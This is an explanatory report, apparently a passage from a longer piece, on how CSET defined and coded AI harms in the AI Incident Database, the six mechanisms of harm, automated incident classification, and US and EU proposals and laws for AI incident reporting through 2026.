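The framework also separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe and verify it: an injury, a financial loss, or damage to property or the environment. Intangible harm includes discrimination, violations of rights and the spread of harmful content. For example, other people can verify a broken arm weeks later, but not a child's distress after watching a violent video. The Dutch scandal involved both kinds, because families fell into debt and the model treated a second nationality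 as a sign of risk.

The presence of AI is not enough to establish the direct link. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase did not count this as an AI harm, because the AI's behaviour had not caused the crash. They did count the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the model in Uber's self-driving car was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised her too late.

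The Delhi case is less clear than it looks. Hoffmann and Frase's test is whether the harm would have occurred if the AI had not been involved or had behaved differently, and a driver in the cab might well have stopped the train. Paeth and colleagues pointed out that this kind of question may be impossible to answer.

The framework leaves each user to define AI. For its own coding, CSET included machine learning and other contemporary techniques but excluded statistical formulas and rule-based software. This definition ruled out a widely used kidney-function equation that had understated the risk to Black patients for decades.

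### From accidents to harms

An AI harm, unlike an accident in the 2021 brief's sense, does not require an unintended failure. It can happen when a user uses the system to hurt someone, an operator makes a mistake, or the system does exactly what its owner wanted and still hurts the people it affects. For example, using an image generator to make fake pornography of a real person is an AI harm even though the software works correctly.

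The tricked targeting system in the school-bus story and the biased algorithm, which were difficult cases under the old definition, both count under the new one. McGregor had made the same choice for the AIID, and recalled rejecting "accidents" as a name for its entries because the word "doesn't cover intended harms".

The broader definition suits a policymaker who wants to know how AI hurts people. It is less useful for judging whether engineers are making AI more reliable, because a total that combines voice-cloning fraud with missed red lights could rise while the software improves. Researchers also can't use that total to test Arnold and Toner's forecast about accidents unless coders also record intent.

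### Where the coders disagreed

CSET staff developed the second scheme and used it to code nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, when they stopped. The published set seems smaller, since Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with these codes in 2024. Two people coded each incident independently, colleagues reviewed the results, and someone rechecked a random selection before publication.

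CSET's definition of AI harm made a considerable difference to the totals. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 14 of the 16 incidents in law enforcement met the definition, but only six of the 15 in education did. Race was the most common basis for unequal treatment, with 43 incidents, of which 37 met the definition. Defence had only two incidents, one of which met it. Missile defence and targeting were among the brief's gravest concerns, but the data contain almost no information about them, presumably because armed forces rarely publicise their software failures.

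Coders agreed most readily about deaths and least about intangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI-powered camera repeatedly followed a linesman's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this a disappointment for the fans watching at home, while others would say that the fans or the official suffered emotional distress, and therefore harm. They disagree about what harm means, so more facts about the camera would not settle the matter.

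CSET refined its definitions and added questions to focus coders on essential details. According to Paeth and colleagues, this reduced the variation between coders but did not remove it, partly because they had different cultural and personal experiences. It was also hard to know whether intangible harm, such as discrimination or misinformation, had occurred or merely could have. For this kind of harm, CSET eventually dropped the distinction between events and issues illustrated by the red-light example.

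CSET does not appear to have published a measure of how often its coders agreed. Someone else could probably calculate one, because the AI Incident Database has separate pages for individual coders, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. Without such a measure, small differences in the charts mean little. For example, the charts show 12 incidents of unequal treatment based on national origin or immigration status and 11 based on disability, but a different pair of coders might have reversed the order.

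### What the reports leave out

Better coding cannot supply information that the reports omit. Hoffmann and Frase found that more than 99% of the database's reports were in English as of March 2023, so it probably undercounts incidents outside English-speaking countries. It also overrepresents newsworthy harms. Developers seldom publish details of how they built a system, which makes technical causes hard to identify. Problems they catch before release rarely appear in the database.

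The count also depends on who is looking for incidents. In the database's contributor rankings, its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, has 902 new incidents and the next named person has 93, so a rise from one year to the next may partly reflect how much time he had.

The largest gap in the data is the number of systems in use. A rate is the number of harms divided by exposure, such as miles driven or decisions made. If reported harms double while use triples, the rate falls by a third, even though the database shows a steep increase. McGregor made this point with autonomous cars, which can become safer per mile while companies deploy more of them. Waymo can publish a crash rate because it knows its mileage. Nobody has an equivalent figure for most of the systems in the AIID, so the probabilities missing from the 2021 brief are still unavailable.

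### Six routes to harm

Incident reports are better evidence of how harm happens. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which CSET published in October 2025, Hoffmann looked for repeated patterns in the events leading to harm in incidents CSET had already coded, and identified six mechanisms.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
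| Misuse | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | Forum users generating hateful speech in celebrities' voices |
| Attack | Someone exploits a weakness in the system's security | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased | Arkansas software that miscalculated home-care hours for disabled people |
| Failure of human oversight | The people supervising a system do not catch or correct it | Reviewers who accepted false accusations of cheating |
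| Integration harm | A working system does damage in its setting | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff unpredictable hours |

The cheating case is an example of automation bias. A testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English test for a British visa. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two employees had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, and they did so for more than half of the flagged tests. Despite this human check, no one questioned the software, even though it flagged nearly every recording. The British government cancelled visas and began deportations. Hoffmann noted that it is unclear whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices, so lack of skill may also have contributed.

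Hoffmann tested the six categories on a random sample of 200 incidents, because CSET had not chosen its earlier incidents at random and the database had grown by more than half since 2023. AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. Allowing for sampling error, failures made up roughly 38% to 51% of the database, though not necessarily of AI harm in the world. Hoffmann could not tell whether another 48 incidents were misuse or harm by design, because outsiders could not see whether someone had abused an ordinary model or built a harmful one. The difference matters for policy because misuse calls for action against users, while harm by design calls for action against developers.

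Among the first hundred incidents, coders had found only four that were deliberate or expected. The much larger share of intentional harm in 2025 is consistent with the spread of cheap image and voice generators, but the samples and definitions differ too much to measure a trend. Hoffmann also reported no second coder for the sample, so the exercise shows that the six categories can cover a wide range of incidents, but not that two people would sort them the same way.

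Hoffmann concluded that different mechanisms need different remedies, and the examples support this well. Better accuracy would not have helped the Starbucks staff, because their software was already doing what the company wanted. Her claim that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities is harder to defend. She did not measure capability, and measuring risk would require the same missing figures on use. Many of her cases do involve simple, single-purpose systems, which rules that apply only to the most powerful models would miss. But simple systems have been in service longer and in more places, so they could dominate the database even if each use were safer. Past incidents are also poor evidence about models more capable than any yet released.

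Her examples may also stretch the definition of AI. The Arkansas software calculated hours of care from questionnaire answers, which sounds closer to the excluded kidney equation than to machine learning.

### Automated coding

CSET's harm categories remained in use after its coding project ended. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described a tool that uses a large language model to code every incident in the AIID, with a severity scale based on CSET's taxonomy. The tool became the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which now has 13 categories of harm. Ten are based on CSET's, and the tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation. For each incident, the model rates every category of harm from negligible to catastrophic. A "negligible" rating can mean either a small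 harm of that type or no reported harm.

The tracker's developers have tested agreement, which CSET apparently never reported. As the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains, they compared several models with labels that human experts had agreed on. One measure was the share of exact matches. The other was quadratic weighted kappa, which suits ordered scales such as severity:

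κ = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*ᵢⱼ

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of incidents that one rater puts at level *i* and the other at level *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The formula squares the gap between the two ratings, so a three-level disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-level disagreement.

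The developers report that the model agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That makes it practical to code the whole database, which two years of coding by hand did not cover. But the model relies on the same news reports as CSET's coders did, with the same gaps. Matching a human expert is also a modest standard for intangible harm, because experts themselves may disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

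## The case for AI incident reporting, drawn from other industries

Developers and operators often have the technical details that news reports leave out, and the 2021 brief suggested a shared repository to collect them. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon, an AI policy analyst, and Heather Frase developed that suggestion into a design. They studied how the United States records failures in hospitals, transport and computer security, and concluded that voluntary reports would not be enough and that the law should require some AI incident reports.

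### The hybrid design

The proposal is a "hybrid" because it combines three kinds of reporting:

- Mandatory reporting: the law requires organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency, and may penalise those that don't.
- Voluntary reporting: companies and individuals report incidents outside the legal requirement to an agency or professional group, which gives them clear guidelines.
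- Citizen reporting: members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups report what they have seen or suffered, as they already do to the AI Incident Database.

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew a chatbot, Tessa, that had reportedly given harmful diet advice. Under the hybrid system, a user could have filed a citizen report with the text of the conversation. The chatbot's operator would have filed a mandatory report if the law covered that kind of harm, or a voluntary one if it did not. The operator can find out why the chatbot said what the user reported. Dixon and Frase wanted all such reports to go to an independent outside body, because a company may never pass on the complaints it receives.

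They also called the framework "federated", meaning that one central government body would set minimum requirements, which other agencies and private organisations would adapt to their own fields. The reason for shared requirements comes from healthcare. More than half of US states base their compulsory hospital reporting on the same national list of serious events, but many have added, dropped or reworded items, so nobody can combine the results. A standard set of categories would prevent this problem in AI incident reporting.

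Under the proposal, an independent agency would also investigate significant incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes. The NTSB looks for root causes and recommends changes but can't enforce them. Developers would also explore the equivalent of a flight recorder, which might save a snapshot of a model's technical data and surroundings during an incident. This seems especially useful for software that changes often, since the version that failed may be gone by the time an investigator arrives. Dixon and Frase acknowledged that companies would worry about trade secrets and security. They left the hardest question, which incidents a company must report, for later work.

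### Testing the comparisons

Their most striking figures come from New York, which requires hospitals to report adverse events. The state's system recorded 11,028 between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals nationally, received 176 reports from New York through its voluntary system, or about one for every 63 in the state's. But the Joint Commission's system is for sentinel events, which cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, while the state's total covers adverse events more broadly. Counting only the New York events that also met the Joint Commission's definition would be fairer and would probably narrow the gap, though it might still be large.

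Another hospital comparison is weaker. Dixon and Frase wrote that a federal voluntary programme had only 103 registered providers in a country with 6,129 hospitals. But their source for the 103 lists patient safety organisations, which collect reports from hospitals, so one of them may represent many hospitals.

They also argued that New York had used its data to make patients safer. The state studied cases in which surgeons operated on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, and introduced new protocols in 2001. Such cases fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. That fall of eight could easily be chance, because if the events occur independently, the standard deviation of the difference between the two years is about √(25 + 17), or 6.5.

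The problem with the transport figures is that they compare investigations with company reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated 42 crashes between 2016 and 2021 that probably involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and Dixon and Frase gave a total of 522 for July 2021 to May 2023. The end date looks like a mistake, because the two official summaries they cite are from June 2022. If the period ended in May 2022, the increase was even steeper. But regulators don't investigate every crash they hear about, so the increase should be measured from the number of crashes that companies had reported before the order. The later total also includes vehicles with higher levels of automation.

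The order brought in hundreds of reports, which gave the regulator more information. But it also changed the share of crashes that companies reported, so the number of reports alone does not establish whether the roads became safer or more dangerous.

The evidence from computer security consists mainly of new rules. As of 2024, federal agencies had one hour to notify the government's cybersecurity agency of an incident, banks had 36 hours to tell their regulators, and credit unions had 72. A 2022 law directed the cybersecurity agency to make operators of critical infrastructure report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if they had paid a ransom. These rules show that Congress and regulators no longer wanted to rely on voluntary reporting, but they don't show whether mandatory reporting works.

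Dixon and Frase praised the cybersecurity rules for their clarity, but Wei and Heim (2025) cited the same rules as an example to avoid. Their paper, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared nine safety-critical industries and noted that 22 federal agencies had imposed at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, some of them duplicates. This duplication undercuts Dixon and Frase's praise but strengthens the case for a common standard.

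Wei and Heim also cited better evidence that compulsory reporting can reduce harm. A 2023 study by Kesari found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states had exempted encrypted data from reporting, even when thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. These results concern harm to consumers, which the hospital and crash totals do not measure. One possible explanation is that companies improved their security to avoid having to report a breach.

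### Voluntary reporting in aviation

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975, making it the main counterexample to the claim that voluntary systems collect few reports. Dixon and Frase mentioned the system only briefly and did not say how many reports it receives.

Wei and Heim attributed the success of the Aviation Safety Reporting System partly to the fact that NASA runs it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can punish pilots, so it gave the job to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the reports in enforcement. A pilot who misheard an altitude and flew too close to another aircraft therefore risks little by reporting it. The FAA also involved the industry early in designing the system.

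The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubted that AI developers would be more willing to take part, since they compete intensely and guard technical details. The AI industry also has almost no labour unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

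Aviation is arguably better evidence for the hybrid proposal than the hospital figures are. Airlines must report certain accidents by law, and voluntary reporting systems have operated alongside the compulsory ones for decades. Aviation also shows that using more than one channel can improve coverage. One study estimated that the FAA received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

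Dixon and Frase wanted incident reporting both to teach people about failures and to hold companies accountable. But Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because people who fear punishment are less likely to volunteer information. The solution may be to send compulsory reports to a regulator and voluntary ones to a separate body that cannot punish anyone. Dixon and Frase's design allows this but does not require it.

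### Rival designs

In November 2023 the National AI Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body, recommended a pilot system in which existing regulators would receive reports of the most concrete and severe events, such as deaths, serious injuries and national-security risks. Dixon and Frase objected that many AI systems do not fit neatly under one regulator, and that the committee had left out intangible harm such as discrimination. The first objection is strong, and the Tessa case illustrates it. The second depends on the purpose of the reporting system, since a company can hardly comply with a duty to report harm that CSET's own coders could not consistently identify.

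In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a national hub that would rely on voluntary reports. They would place it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does not regulate companies, citing NASA's role in aviation as a precedent. Contributors could stay anonymous to everyone except the hub's staff, and those who shared their data could get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports. That reward addresses the lack of incentive that Dixon and Frase saw in voluntary systems. The hub would also accept reports of hazards, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, before any harm occurred. Croxton and colleagues estimated the cost at $10–25 million a year from the budgets of two other federal programmes, so the figure is rough.

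*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a narrower design focused on national security. Developers would report incidents to a government agency, which would help them improve their security and safety procedures.

Another challenge came from within CSET, where Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* that relying on existing agencies was the most effective way to govern AI in the near term. A new agency would take years to fund and staff, and it is probably easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry. They tested the idea on the FAA, which already has the power to certify aircraft and license pilots. The FAA seemed to need no new powers to regulate AI on board aircraft, but it would have to change its procedures. Its software checks assume that a program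 gives repeatable results and that engineers can trace every requirement, which is difficult to apply to machine learning. The FAA also did not appear to employ the experts needed to make these changes.

The two CSET papers favor different approaches, but these could be combined. Corrigan and colleagues wrote that central and sector-based approaches are "not mutually exclusive" and conceded that some chatbots may not fall under any particular agency. In the FedScoop article *AI won't pause for the election, and AI regulation shouldn't either*, Daniels and Corrigan recommended that each agency collect data on AI incidents in its own field, and suggested that agencies could share it to find wider trends. That sharing would work much better if all the agencies used the same categories, which is what Dixon and Frase meant by a federated framework.

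A workable combination might look like the National Response Center, which the US Coast Guard runs. The center takes reports of many kinds of incident, then forwards those about oil spills to the environmental regulator and those about train accidents to the railroad regulator. A similar office for AI could forward a report about a cockpit system to the FAA and keep reports that no existing agency covers. NIST could receive voluntary reports separately, so that companies would have less reason to fear punishment.

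Agencies can start collecting data now under their existing powers, but a compulsory national standard would probably need a new law. If Congress does not act, the agencies will create their own forms, which a later standard will have to replace. Dixon and Frase's comparison with hospitals shows how hard it is to combine records after each authority has chosen its own definitions.

### What a report should contain

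*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), which CSET published in January 2025, sets out a template for compulsory reports with nine components: the type of event, the type of harm, its mechanism, its severity, technical information, the circumstances, the people and organisations involved, the response, and the ethical impact. Developers would have to submit standard documents describing the system, the model and its training data. This material is probably the most valuable part of the list because the existing databases lack it.

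The template uses seven categories of harm from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) instead of CSET's own division into tangible and intangible harm. Dixon and Frase thought more descriptive categories would make the data easier to analyse.

The 2025 version of CSET's framework required reports of near misses but not of hazards, because too many reports could overwhelm the system. Its definition of a near miss may still produce too many. One example it gives is a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other cars are at the intersection, so a company might have to report every missed stop sign. CSET's 2023 framework did not count a similar case, running a red light at an empty junction, as a near miss. Wei and Heim cited an estimate that near misses can be 300 times as common as events that cause harm. They also found that other industries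 usually require reports only of severe harm and let people report near misses voluntarily.

The template would not provide the missing figures on use either. One of its severity factors is "exposed population size", but Dixon and Frase defined this as the number of people the incident harmed, not the number who used the system. An investigation agency might obtain the number of users in individual cases, but a standard report would not include it.

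### The laws in late 2026

The United States still has no national system like the one CSET proposed. California and New York have laws on frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose AI), and the European Union has a broader law, the AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems |
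| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | National regulators |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Start of the duty | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |

California's reporting deadline falls to 24 hours when the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. New York's 72-hour deadline, described in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, matches the one Congress set for reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

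Both state laws have two of the three channels in the hybrid proposal, since developers must report and members of the public may. They require much less information than CSET's template does. SB 53, as published on CounselStack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for New York. Neither law requires reports to include severity, the number of people harmed or the model's training data. The question about internal use is a good addition, because CSET's template has no specific field for it and outsiders are unlikely to see what happens inside a company before a model's release.

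The laws also cover a small part of what CSET had in mind. They apply only to "critical safety incidents" at frontier developers, which leaves out cases like the Arkansas home-care software. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 exempts the California reports from the state's public-records law, though the state may share them with the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Confidentiality may encourage frank reports, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking the state's conclusions against the originals.

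Under New York's law, a new oversight office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative way to report incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If the federal government adopted a common reporting form, companies might be able to use it in New York without a change in state law.

The EU AI Act comes closer to CSET's broad view of harm because it counts violations of rights, as well as physical damage, as serious incidents. Companies can send an incomplete first report and add the results of their investigation later. Digital Policy Alert lists August 2, 2026 as the start of the reporting duty, but in July The National Law Review reported that the EU had postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Since the duty applies to providers of those systems, it may have little practical effect until those dates.

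The resemblance between these laws and CSET's proposal is not evidence that CSET influenced them. The EU had already proposed mandatory reporting when Dixon and Frase wrote, and they cited the EU proposal as a precedent. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models*, names Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. A working group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had also recommended incident reporting, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN 63* noted. New York then took much of the text of its law from California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

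CSET's documented influence is on other researchers. Wei and Heim, for example, cited the federated framework as one way to connect separate reporting systems. In October 2025, after California had passed its law, Hoffmann still recommended that policymakers establish an AI incident reporting regime.
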